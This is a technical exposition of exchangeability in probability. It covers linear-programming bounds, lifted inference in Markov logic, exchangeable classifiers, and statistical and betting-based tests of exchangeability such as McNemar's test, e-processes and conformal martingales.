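For a symmetric problem, then, we can restrict the program to exchangeable distributions without believing that the events are exchangeable. The unknowns become the count probabilities q_0, …, q_N. For the example we find the largest and smallest values of q_2 + q_3, given that the q's are nonnegative, add up to 1 and satisfy

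q_1 + 2q_2 + 3q_3 = 1.2.

With a hundred events, the program shrinks from about 10^30 unknowns to 101.

The range for "A but not B" changed because the question is not symmetric. Averaging over orders replaces its probability with the mean over the six ordered pairs of different events. That mean is at most 1/3 for any distribution, although one of the six probabilities can be 0.4. The proof also fails if we require independence, because averaging over orders can destroy independence. It doesn't cover infinite extendibility either, because averaging an arbitrary distribution gives an exchangeable one that need not be infinitely extendible.

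Every linear program here that has a solution has one at a corner of the set of distributions that fit the data, so comparing the number of corners with and without exchangeability shows how much simpler the exchangeable problem is. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2022) counts the corners when each event has probability 0.4 and nothing else is assumed. The formula of Fontana and colleagues gives the number under exchangeability.

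| Number of events | Corners with no symmetry | Corners if exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 5,162 | 7 |
| 6 | 1,251,069 | 12 |

When the data are not symmetric, grouping the cells can still give a smaller linear program, but its bounds may be too wide. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) studies three such groupings for bounding the probability that at least one event occurs. For two of them, it gives additional constraints that make the bounds strictly better.

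### Events that logic connects

Exchangeability is easy to combine with logical rules in a linear program, but the combination can have unintended consequences. Suppose a designer declares three events exchangeable: A, "the first pump leaks"; B, "the second pump leaks"; and C, "at least one of the pumps leaks".

Since C means "A or B", the cell "A and B but not C" is impossible. Exchangeability gives every cell with count 2 the same probability, so "A and C but not B" and "B and C but not A" also get probability 0. "C alone" is also impossible, so every cell with count 1 gets probability 0. Only "all three" and "none" can have positive probability. The system will therefore infer that if one pump leaks, the other certainly does, although the designer only wanted to say that the pumps are alike.

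Setting the F ratios to 1 for each pair gives the same result. C is no more probable than A only if B never happens without A, and no more probable than B only if A never happens without B.

The designer should declare only A and B exchangeable and let the definition determine C. If each pump leaks with probability 0.4, the probability of C is then between 0.4 and 0.8. If the designer instead declares all three events exchangeable and enters 0.4 for A and 0.5 for C, the inputs contradict each other and the program has no solution. A linear-programming solver would report this contradiction but not the first mistake, because "all or none" is a coherent opinion.

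### Inference by counting

Ursic's programs give bounds when the information is incomplete. Many later systems instead define a single joint distribution and then compute probabilities from it. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014) showed when exchangeability makes this computation fast.

They take their examples from Markov logic, a language for stating uncertain rules about individuals, each with a weight. A complete description of what is true gets a factor of e^w for every case in which it satisfies a rule of weight w. The product of these factors is its score, and dividing by the sum of the scores of all possible descriptions gives its probability.

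One example has a single rule with weight 1.5: "x smokes and y smokes". The rule applies to every ordered pair of people, including a person paired with herself, so n smokers satisfy it in n² cases. A particular pattern of smokers and non-smokers therefore has probability

e^(1.5n²)/Z,

where Z is the sum of all the scores. No two people's smoking is independent in this model, even if we know about everyone else. Alice smokes with probability 0.82 if nobody else does, 0.989 if one other person does, and 0.9994 if two others do.

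The usual fast algorithms rely on independence. Their running time grows exponentially with the treewidth of the model, roughly the number of variables that they have to handle together. In this model everyone is connected to everyone else, so those algorithms would have to handle all the people at once. But the probability of a pattern depends only on n, so the smoking events are exchangeable. There are C(N, n) patterns with n smokers, and

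Z = Σ_n C(N, n) e^(1.5n²).

For a thousand people this sum has 1,001 terms, whereas adding the scores one pattern at a time would involve about 10^301. The same sum works when we have evidence about individuals. If we know that Alice smokes and Bob does not, the number of matching patterns with n smokers is C(N − 2, n − 1), and we use these counts in the sum.

Niepert and Van den Broeck's first theorem generalizes this to partial exchangeability, where patterns with the same summary have equal probability. Suppose an algorithm can quickly compute the probability of a given pattern and, for any evidence and any value of the summary, can find a matching pattern or establish that there is none. It can then find the most probable complete pattern in time polynomial in the number of values the summary can take. If it can also count the matching patterns quickly, it can compute the probability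 of any evidence in polynomial time. Efficient reasoning therefore requires not only partial exchangeability but also a summary with few values and patterns that are easy to count.

### Exchangeable blocks and relations

People in such models usually have several properties. If smoking makes cancer more likely, we can't swap "Alice smokes" with "Alice has cancer", nor can we swap "Alice has cancer" with "Bob has cancer" while leaving who smokes unchanged. But we can swap Alice and Bob if we swap both properties together. Likewise, the two married couples in the previous section are exchangeable, although we can't swap the two men separately.

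Niepert and Van den Broeck call this an exchangeable decomposition. It divides the events into blocks of equal size w, the width, and whole blocks can trade places. Each block has 2^w possible patterns, and the summary is the number of blocks with each pattern. For smoking and cancer the width is 2, and the summary records how many people belong to each of four groups. With k blocks, the number of possible summaries is

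C(k + 2^w − 1, 2^w − 1).

For a fixed width, this grows as a polynomial in k, and by the theorem, inference is then polynomial in the number of events. But the width has a large effect. The table gives the number of summaries for a hundred people.

| Properties per person | Patterns of all the events | Possible summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 101 |
| 2 | 10^60 | 176,851 |
| 3 | 10^90 | 26 billion |
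| 4 | 10^120 | 2 × 10^18 |

So even with only four properties per person, listing all the summaries for a hundred people is impractical, although the algorithm counts as polynomial.

Relations between people require a further step. Consider the rule "if x smokes and x and y are friends, then y smokes", again with weight 1.5. Once we know who smokes, the friendships are independent of one another, so we can add up the scores for each ordered pair separately. If x smokes and y does not, a friendship breaks the rule, and the two possibilities have scores 1 and e^1.5. For every other pair both possibilities have score e^1.5. A pair of a smoker and a non-smoker therefore multiplies the total by (1 + e^1.5)/(2e^1.5) = 0.612, relative to any other pair. With n smokers among N people there are n(N − n) such pairs, so the probability of a pattern is proportional to

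0.612^(n(N − n)).

The smoking events are thus exchangeable after we sum over the friendships. In a group of ten, the probability that nobody smokes is 0.44, and the probability that everybody smokes is also 0.44. Each person smokes with probability 0.5, so each of these probabilities would be only 0.001 if the ten events were independent.

Niepert and Van den Broeck prove that this method works for every Markov logic model whose rules mention at most two individuals at a time. In such models, one can compute the probability of a statement about individual properties, and possibly a fixed number of relations, in time polynomial in the number of people, whatever the evidence about individual properties. This explains the success of "lifted" inference, a family of algorithms that reason about groups of interchangeable individuals without listing them. According to Niepert and Van den Broeck,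 all exact algorithms of this kind essentially construct a summary, go through its values and count the patterns for each.

### A comparison with naive Bayes

Niepert and Domingos (2014), in *Exchangeable Variable Models*, ran the kind of experiment that Ursic's note lacks, comparing exchangeability with the naive Bayes classifier. This classifier sorts items into classes by assuming that their features are independent within each class. For emails, the classes might be spam and not spam, and each feature is whether a certain word appears.

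Their alternative divides the words into groups for each class. Words in the same group are exchangeable, and different groups are independent. With n words and k classes, both methods have k + kn − 1 free parameters, because each class needs n numbers under either assumption. Any advantage of the exchangeable model therefore can't come from extra parameters. The table gives the share of test items that each method classified correctly with two classes.

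| Task | Exchangeable groups | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Spam among company emails | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.826 | 0.794 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Odd or even number of 1s | 0.958 | 0.497 |

The difference for digits was not statistically significant. The last task is artificial and suits exchangeability perfectly. Each item is a random string of a thousand 0s and 1s, and its class depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd. No single 0 or 1 gives any information about the class, so naive Bayes does no better than guessing. A linear support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 0.859 on the film reviews, better than the exchangeable model, but did worse than it on the newsgroup posts and the emails.

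Niepert and Domingos also fitted both kinds of model to twelve data sets without known classes and measured how much probability the models gave to new data. The exchangeable model did at least as well on eleven, though when it did better, the margin was often small.

These results support Ursic's claim for text, where there are thousands of features and most are rare, but they don't show that the words are exchangeable. The program put two words in different groups only if a statistical test found that their frequencies within the class differed, which amounts to checking whether Ursic's F is 1. In the newsgroup data, it sorted almost 20,000 words into about 19 groups. A group of equally rare words could include "goalie", "puck" and "sonnet", and the first two surely appear together more often than either does with the third. Niepert and Domingos suggest that grouping helps partly because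 pooling many noisy words makes the estimates more stable. That advantage doesn't require the words to be exactly exchangeable.

### Present limits of lifted inference

Even perfect symmetry among individuals does not guarantee fast inference when rules can involve three individuals at a time instead of two. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) constructs a sentence about three individuals at a time for which the counting problem is #P₁-complete. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give polynomial-time methods for a whole class of counting problems, and nobody knows of any such methods.

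This boundary affects any model with an order in time, because the rule "if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z" involves three individuals. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, avoid the problem by building the order into the language, so that no rule has to define it. With one order, inference time remains polynomial in the number of individuals. With two unrelated orders, such as people by age and by income, inference is #P₁-hard. They also found that it stays polynomial with two orders if the rules can use the first in full but the second only to tell which individual comes immediately after which.

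"Polynomial" here refers only to the number of individuals, and the exponent can be large. For rules such as "a person adopts a habit exactly when at least k of her friends have adopted it", the exponent in the best earlier method grew with the square of k. Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*, reduced this to linear growth, and their program ran orders of magnitude faster in tests. Their method adds individuals one at a time and tracks how many there are of each type. They also proved that inference remains polynomial for rules about remainders, such as "everyone has an even number of friends". They don't expect any method to run in time polynomial in the length of the rules as well, because it would also solve a general counting problem in logic that is thought to be intractable.

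Evidence can destroy the symmetry that these methods need. Learning who smokes is harmless, since it only divides people into smokers and non-smokers. A list of who is friends with whom may leave no two people interchangeable, and inference given such a list is #P-hard in general. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013), in *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference*, showed that the difficulty depends on the list's Boolean rank, which is the smallest number of statements of the form "everyone in this group is a friend of everyone in that group" that together produce the list. If the rank stays below a fixed limit, inference is efficient. They therefore suggest replacing a complicated list with a similar one of low rank, which loses some accuracy.

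Estimates from data cause a similar problem. Even if two employees affect a company's revenue in exactly the same way, the numbers a program learns for them will differ slightly, and an algorithm that looks for exact symmetry will find none. Luttermann, Speller and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity*, treat entries as equal if they differ by at most a small proportion ε, and replace them with their average. Their models are products of small tables. If they average k of these tables, the odds of any statement change by at most a factor of

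(1 + ε)^(2k).

For seven tables, this bound is 1.15 when ε is 0.01 and 3.8 when ε is 0.1. In their tests, the errors were far smaller than the bound, and the speedup grew exponentially with model size. They made the test data by adding random noise to exactly symmetric tables, so the tests don't show what happens when the differences are real.

Approximate symmetry is also harder to detect. If swapping any two variables leaves the table exactly unchanged, so does any reordering, so it is enough to check pairs. Luttermann and colleagues show that checking pairs is not enough for approximate symmetry, because small differences accumulate over several swaps. For example, suppose the table for four yes-no events gives 1 to "only the first two occur", 1.21 to "only the last two occur", and 1.1 to each of the other four patterns with two events. A single swap never changes the value by more than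 10%, but getting from the first pattern to the second takes two swaps, and their values differ by 21%.

Whether to average such differences away depends on where they come from. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) considers systems in which a neural network identifies objects and logical rules then apply to them. If the network gives two objects different scores, they are no longer interchangeable, and the paper's method can't use the symmetry between them. The paper treats this as correct, because the scores may be evidence that the objects really differ. Luttermann and colleagues would average the scores if they were close enough. A 5% difference could be noise in one application and useful evidence in another, so the designer has to choose ε using knowledge of the application.

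## How can exchangeability be tested?

Both a person's opinion and a process that produces data can fail to be exchangeable. We can check an opinion by arithmetic because it consists of stated probabilities. We observe only the outcomes of a process, so we have to test it statistically, and such a test can find evidence against exchangeability but can't prove that the process is exchangeable.

### Checking a person's probabilities

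If a person has given a probability to every cell, we only have to check whether cells with equal counts have equal probabilities. The rain example fails this check.

For a person's opinion about ten events to be exchangeable, 1,013 equalities between her probabilities must hold. That is too many to check one by one, so it is easier to ask her about trades. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 1 if a certain pattern of outcomes occurs, and someone offers to exchange it for a ticket on the same pattern with the outcomes of two neighbouring events swapped. If she is indifferent to every such trade, her opinion is exchangeable, because a series of neighbouring swaps can produce any reordering.

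She may have good reason to think that the order matters, so failing this check is not a mistake. We also learn nothing about the data if she passes. To test data, a statistician assumes that the process that produced them gives each pattern a definite chance, then looks for evidence that reordering a pattern changes its chance.

### Repeated groups of events

Exchangeability is easiest to test when the same set of events repeats many times. Suppose a factory uses machines with two pumps each, and an inspector examines 100 of these machines after a year. For each machine, A is the event that the first pump leaked, and B is the event that the second leaked.

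| | Second pump leaked | Second pump did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| First pump leaked | 40 | 25 |
| First pump did not leak | 10 | 25 |

If A and B are exchangeable, a machine with exactly one leak is equally likely to have it in either pump. The 35 machines with one leak should therefore divide like 35 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares the two off-diagonal counts:

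χ² = (25 − 10)²/(25 + 10) = 6.43.

Under exchangeability this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if exchangeability holds, is about 0.011. An exact calculation with 35 coin tosses gives 0.017. The inspector has fairly strong evidence that the first pump leaks more often. Ursic's ratio F would be 1 under exchangeability, and its estimate here is 2.5. The other 65 machines don't affect the test, because exchangeability doesn't restrict how often the two pumps leak together.

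For groups of N events, Fontana and Semeraro give a likelihood-ratio test in *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions*. It compares the number of groups O observed in each cell with the number E that exchangeability predicts. To find E, we take the number of groups with count k and divide it equally among the C(N, k) cells with that count. The statistic is

2 Σ O ln(O/E),

where cells with no observations contribute nothing. Under exchangeability it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2^N − 1 − N degrees of freedom, one for each equality that exchangeability imposes. For the pumps it gives 6.64, with a p-value of 0.010.

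Fontana and Semeraro applied a version of this test to 40,000 coin tosses that two Berkeley undergraduates made in 2009, arranged in groups of five. Their hypothesis also fixed the probability of heads at 1/2, which raised the degrees of freedom from 26 to 27. The statistic was 39.49, just below the 5% critical value of 40.11, so they did not reject the hypothesis. The tosses might still fail a test of exchangeability alone, because dropping the condition on heads could only lower the statistic but would also lower the critical value, to 38.89.

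Running McNemar's test on every pair of events can miss a large departure from exchangeability. Let A and B be events that always happen or fail together, and let C be an independent event, all with probability 1/2. In 100 groups we expect 25 in which all three occur, 25 with only A and B, 25 with only C and 25 with none. No pair fails the test, because A occurs without C as often as C occurs without A, the same is true of B and C, and A and B never occur without each other. Under exchangeability, the three ways for exactly two events to occur would be equally likely, but here A and B occur without C 25 times and the other two combinations never occur. With exactly these counts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 109.9 on four degrees of freedom, and the 5% critical value is 9.49.

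Comparing how often each pair occurs together would reveal this failure, because A and B occur together half the time and A and C only a quarter of the time. With more events, comparing pairs is not enough. In the earlier example, A and B are heads on two fair tosses and C is the event that the tosses differ. If we add D, heads on a third toss, every pair has probability 1/4, but A, B and C never occur together, while every other triple has probability 1/8. A full check has to compare selections of every size up to N − 1.

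The full likelihood-ratio test requires too much data once there are more than a few events. Ten events give 1,024 cells, one for each possible sequence of outcomes, and the chi-square approximation is unreliable unless most cells are expected to contain several groups. Shuffling the outcomes within each group avoids this approximation. Under exchangeability, the shuffled data show how large any chosen statistic would be by chance.

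These tests assume that the groups are independent, and they can miss departures from exchangeability that cancel out. If the first pump is weaker in half the machines and the second is weaker in the other half, the two pumps' failure totals will balance. The pumps are exchangeable for someone who can't tell the two kinds of machine apart, but not for an engineer who can.

### A single sequence

Ten days of weather form a single group of ten events, so we have no cell frequencies to compare. But if r of n events occur, exchangeability makes all C(n, r) orders equally probable, whatever the distribution of the count. We can choose a feature of the order, work out its distribution over all the orders, and see whether the observed value is extreme. Statisticians call this a permutation test.

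One such feature is the number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same outcome. The sequence 1111100000 has two runs. Five 1s and five 0s can come in 252 orders:

| Number of runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 2 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 72 | 48 | 32 | 8 | 2 |

The probability of two runs is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. If too many runs would also have counted as evidence, the p-value is twice that. Schwarz's example of twenty alternating tosses has twenty runs, and only 2 of the 184,756 possible orders have that many.

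If events are exchangeable, a sequence with five 1s and five 0s is equally likely to be in any of the 252 possible orders. So 1111100000 is evidence against exchangeability only because there is a plausible alternative, such as weather that tends to last, under which long runs are more likely. The statistician has to choose which feature to test, such as the number of runs, before seeing the data, because every sequence is unusual in some respect. The choice also determines what the test can detect. The sequence 0011 repeated five times follows a strict rule, but a test that counts runs would probably miss it, because it has ten runs and random orders of ten 1s and ten 0s average eleven.

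For longer sequences there are too many orders to list, so statisticians compare the data with a sample of random shuffles. If m of K shuffles have a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is

(1 + m)/(K + 1).

Kang and Seo (2026), in *DOMIC*, use this formula to look for changes in how two series, such as stock prices and Treasury yields, depend on each other. Under exchangeability, the p-value is at most α with probability at most α, for any sample size. In such series, one day's values often influence the next day's, and shuffling single days would then give misleading p-values. In that case, Kang and Seo shuffle blocks of consecutive days, which assumes only that the blocks are exchangeable. Their guarantee holds if they fix the shuffling scheme in advance. They have not proved it for their full procedure, in which the data determine whether to shuffle days or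 blocks.

In the 1960s Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf found a way to avoid choosing a feature. As Vovk describes it, they considered every method of assigning p-values that a computer can approximate from above. One of these methods gives the smallest p-values, up to a constant factor, so it detects any regularity that any other method detects. They called a sequence "Bernoulli" if this p-value is not small. The method is of little use for short sequences because nobody knows the constant.

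### Why a sequence can't confirm exchangeability

A sequence that passes a test may still come from a process that is not exchangeable. For example, the process could follow a rule that produces that sequence every time. The process could also be exchangeable up to today and change tomorrow.

Some departures from exchangeability are almost impossible to detect, even in an endless sequence. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a first toss with probability 0.1 of heads, followed by tosses with probability 0.2. The sequence is not exchangeable, but only the first toss provides evidence of this. The probability that a test rejects exchangeability can therefore be at most 0.1 higher than if every toss had probability 0.2.

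We also can't tell from an endless sequence whether its source is i.i.d. or merely exchangeable. Suppose a test of the i.i.d. hypothesis has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every θ. By the representation theorem, any exchangeable distribution for an endless sequence is an average of i.i.d. ones. The test's false-alarm rate under that distribution is therefore an average of rates no higher than 5%, so it is also at most 5%. Vovk concludes that every test of one hypothesis is an equally good test of the other.

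For a fixed number of events, a test can distinguish the i.i.d. hypothesis from exchangeability. Suppose someone announces in advance that she will reject the i.i.d. hypothesis if exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads. Vovk calculates that this result has probability at most 2.52% if the tosses are i.i.d., so her test is valid at the 5% level. But an even split is certain when she draws all the balls from a shuffled urn of 500 white and 500 black, and those draws are exchangeable, so the result is no evidence against exchangeability.

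Vovk also shows that, for 1,000 yes-no events, any set of sequences is at most about 40 times as probable under an exchangeable distribution as under the i.i.d. distribution that gives it the highest probability. A result with probability below 0.0001 under every i.i.d. distribution therefore has probability below 0.004 under every exchangeable one.

### Testing while the data arrive

An ordinary test at the 5% level is designed to be run once. Someone who repeats it after every toss and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise false alarms much more often than 5% of the time.

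A betting test avoids this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the outcomes without borrowing. The odds are set so that her capital doesn't grow on average if the hypothesis is true. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that, in that case, the probability of her capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. A statistician can therefore watch for as long as she likes and reject the hypothesis if the capital reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

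The capital is a martingale if its expected value after the next bet always equals its present value, and a supermartingale if it is never higher. An e-process is a more general nonnegative quantity, calculated from the data so far, whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, whatever rule the observer uses to stop. The threshold of 20 works for every e-process.

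For exchangeability, a gambler who bets on each outcome in turn can never win. Suppose a head would multiply her capital by a and a tail would multiply it by b. I.i.d. tosses are exchangeable for every θ, so the bet must not favour her for any θ:

θa + (1 − θ)b ≤ 1.

As θ approaches 1, this requires a ≤ 1, and as θ approaches 0, it requires b ≤ 1, so her capital can't rise whichever outcome occurs. Knowing past outcomes doesn't help her, because every finite record is possible for every θ between 0 and 1.

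Ramdas and colleagues prove this result from a more general one. If a capital process is a supermartingale under two distributions, it is also one under any process that follows the first distribution for a while and then switches to the second, even if the data determine whether it switches. Switching coins before every toss can reproduce any process with yes-no outcomes. A capital process that can't grow on average for any coin therefore can't grow on average for any such process, so it can't detect departures from exchangeability.

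### One gambler for each coin

Ramdas and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an e-process that is not a supermartingale. They imagine a separate gambler for each θ, who tests only the hypothesis that the tosses are i.i.d. with that θ, and they report the capital of the poorest gambler. If the true value is θ, the gambler for θ has an expected capital of at most 1. The poorest gambler never has more than she does, so the reported capital also has an expected value of at most 1. As before, the bound also holds for infinite exchangeable sequences.

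All the gamblers bet on the same alternative, that each outcome may depend on the one before. A gambler's capital is the probability of the data under this alternative, divided by their probability for her θ. The poorest gambler is the one whose θ fits the data best, so with r successes in n trials the e-process is

R = P(data under the alternative) / [(r/n)^r (1 − r/n)^(n − r)].

The alternative is a mixture of Markov chains. It assigns probability 1/2 to either outcome of the first trial. After that, if the latest outcome had occurred m times before and was followed by a success k of those times, it assigns probability (k + 1/2)/(m + 1) to a success on the next trial. Ramdas and colleagues chose this mixture because it has a simple formula and its predictions adapt to the data almost as fast as possible.

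For alternating tosses, R passes 20 at the tenth toss, reaching about 34, and grows to about 17,000 after twenty tosses. For the sequence 1111100000, R is only 3.8, although the runs test gives a p-value of 0.008. The e-process is weaker on short sequences because it allows the observer to stop at any time and must estimate from the data how the outcomes depend on one another.

De Finetti could use R without believing in objective chances. If someone considers the tosses part of an endless exchangeable sequence, their probability for a record is an average of the probabilities given by coins with different biases, so it can't be higher than the probability given by the best-fitting coin. The record therefore favours the Markov mixture over any such opinion by a factor of at least R. Someone who initially thought the mixture a thousand times less probable than exchangeability would, after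 twenty alternating tosses, think it at least seventeen times as probable as exchangeability.

The guarantee doesn't cover every finite exchangeable sequence. Suppose the gamblers bet everything on strict alternation, starting with tails. If the first five tosses follow this pattern, they have probability 0.0346 under the best-fitting coin, so the poorest gambler has 1/0.0346 = 28.9 and the test rejects. But suppose the five outcomes come from drawing every ball from a shuffled urn with three black balls (tails) and two white balls (heads). The alternating order then has probability 1/10, so the poorest gambler's expected capital is 2.9, above the guaranteed limit of 1, even though the draws are exchangeable.

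### What the e-process detects

Ramdas and colleagues prove that R grows exponentially if the frequencies of the four kinds of transition converge and successes follow successes at a different rate than they follow failures. The growth rate of ln R is the entropy per outcome of the best-fitting coin minus that of the best-fitting Markov chain. If the probability of rain is 0.8 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one, the rate is 0.128, so R grows by about 14% a day in the long run. They also applied the test to 4,404 days of rain records for north London from 2007 to 2019. It rained on 59% of the days, and the test clearly rejected exchangeability.

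The test misses patterns that don't show up in single transitions. In an endless repetition of 0011, a 1 follows a 1 as often as it follows a 0, and R shrinks to zero. A version of the test that predicts each outcome from the previous two detects this pattern. Ramdas and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of versions that use longer and longer histories. Given enough data, this average detects Markov dependence of any length.

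R can also grow large after a change it was not designed to detect. In a simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, the probability of heads was 0.1 for 5,000 tosses and 0.4 for the next 5,000. R fell during the first half but passed 10^20 by the end. Most of the heads came in the second half, when the next toss was also more likely to be heads, so over the whole record heads followed about 34% of heads but only 22% of tails. But if the probability stays at 0.4, this difference disappears as the record gets longer, and R eventually falls back towards zero.

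### Betting with less information

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, keep a single gambler but have her bet on outcomes two at a time. Before each bet she learns which two outcomes come next, but not their order. If they are the same, she doesn't bet. If there is one success and one failure, exchangeability gives both orders probability 1/2, whatever θ is and whatever happened earlier. She therefore bets at even odds and can win if she predicts the order better than chance.

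In the rain example, suppose the last day was wet and the next pair contains one wet and one dry day. "Wet, dry" has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and "dry, wet" has 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the wet day comes first with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73. The best bet multiplies her capital by 1.45 if the wet day comes first and by 0.55 if the dry day does. She doesn't know these probabilities at the start, so she estimates them from earlier days.

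Saha and Ramdas prove that her capital grows exponentially under Markov dependence. Their formula gives a growth rate of 0.016 per day for the rain example, about an eighth of the e-process's rate. The rate is lower mainly because the weather is the same on both days in 76% of pairs, and she can't bet on those. The e-process also did better than pairwise betting in their simulations with yes-no outcomes. But the e-process works only for outcomes with a few possible values, whereas pairwise betting also works for measurements. For example, pairwise betting rejected exchangeability for hourly readings of six air pollutants at a station in Beijing.

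Another way to give the gambler less information is to use a conformal martingale, in which she sees random numbers instead of the outcomes. When the nth outcome arrives, let k be the number of successes so far, including the new one. If the new outcome is a success, a computer draws a random number between 0 and k/n, and if it is a failure, between k/n and 1. Under exchangeability, the latest outcome is a success with probability k/n, given k. The random number is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever k is. The numbers are also provably independent of one another. The gambler bets that they are not independent and uniform.

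Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, tried this on simulated Markov chains with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outcomes. The probability of a success was 0.6 after a success and 0.4 after a failure in one case, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other. Their best betting method ended with almost as much capital as a gambler who had seen the outcomes and bet against the best-fitting coin. But it was built for chains with known probabilities, whereas the e-process has to learn them. A general-purpose method, the Simple Jumper, performed poorly. It bets that the random numbers will stay high or stay low for a while, so it is better suited to detecting a change in the success rate than dependence between neighbouring outcomes.

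| | E-process | Pairwise betting | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gambler bets on | the next outcome, against every θ at once | the order of two outcomes | random numbers based on the outcomes |
| When the observer may stop | at any time | after an even number of outcomes | at a time chosen from the random numbers alone |
| Kinds of outcome | yes-no or a few categories | any | any |

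The restrictions on stopping matter in practice. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2026) simulated i.i.d. tosses with probability 0.3 of heads and stopped at the first five tails in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the capital of a conformal martingale averaged 1.39 when they stopped, so it was not a valid e-process, while R averaged 0.25. The observer chose when to stop by looking at the tosses, which the gambler couldn't see. Rejecting exchangeability when the capital reaches 20 is still safe, because the probability of this ever happening is at most 1/20 if the tosses are exchangeable. But when the observer uses the tosses to decide when to stop, she can't treat the capital at that point as a valid measure of evidence or average it with R.

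Choe and Ramdas solve this with an adjuster, a function that reduces the highest capital reached so far to a value that is safe to report at any time. One simple adjuster turns a maximum of m into √m − 1. Because the capital reaches m with probability at most 1/m, the expected value of √m − 1 is at most 1. This adjuster reduces a peak of 10^20 to about 10^10, but better ones reduce it by only a logarithmic factor. The observer can then average the adjusted value with R to get a test that responds to both dependence and a change in the success rate.

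### Lower thresholds

The threshold of 20 often gives a false-alarm rate below 5%. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly where the difference comes from. If the capital is a martingale, then under the hypothesis

1 = 20 × P(the capital reaches 20 by time N) + V + R_N.

V is the expected amount by which the capital jumps past 20, counted as zero if it never gets there. R_N is the expected capital at time N, counting only cases where it has not yet reached 20. The larger V and R_N are, the lower the false-alarm rate. A supermartingale adds a further term for the capital the gambler loses on average through unfavourable bets.

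In a million simulations of the Simple Jumper on exchangeable data, a threshold of 20 gave a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% after 200 observations and 4.4% after 2,000. Someone who commits to stopping after 200 observations could therefore use a lower threshold and detect more departures from exchangeability. The simulation covers every exchangeable distribution because the random numbers are uniform and independent under all of them.

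De la Peña and colleagues show the benefit of a lower threshold in a simpler test of whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 or 0.6. With at most 150 tosses, lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises the probability of detecting the biased coin from 64% to 71% and keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5%. The rate can exceed 5% if the observer continues beyond 150 tosses. A threshold found by simulation is also only an estimate, so she needs to allow for simulation error before she can guarantee the 5% level.
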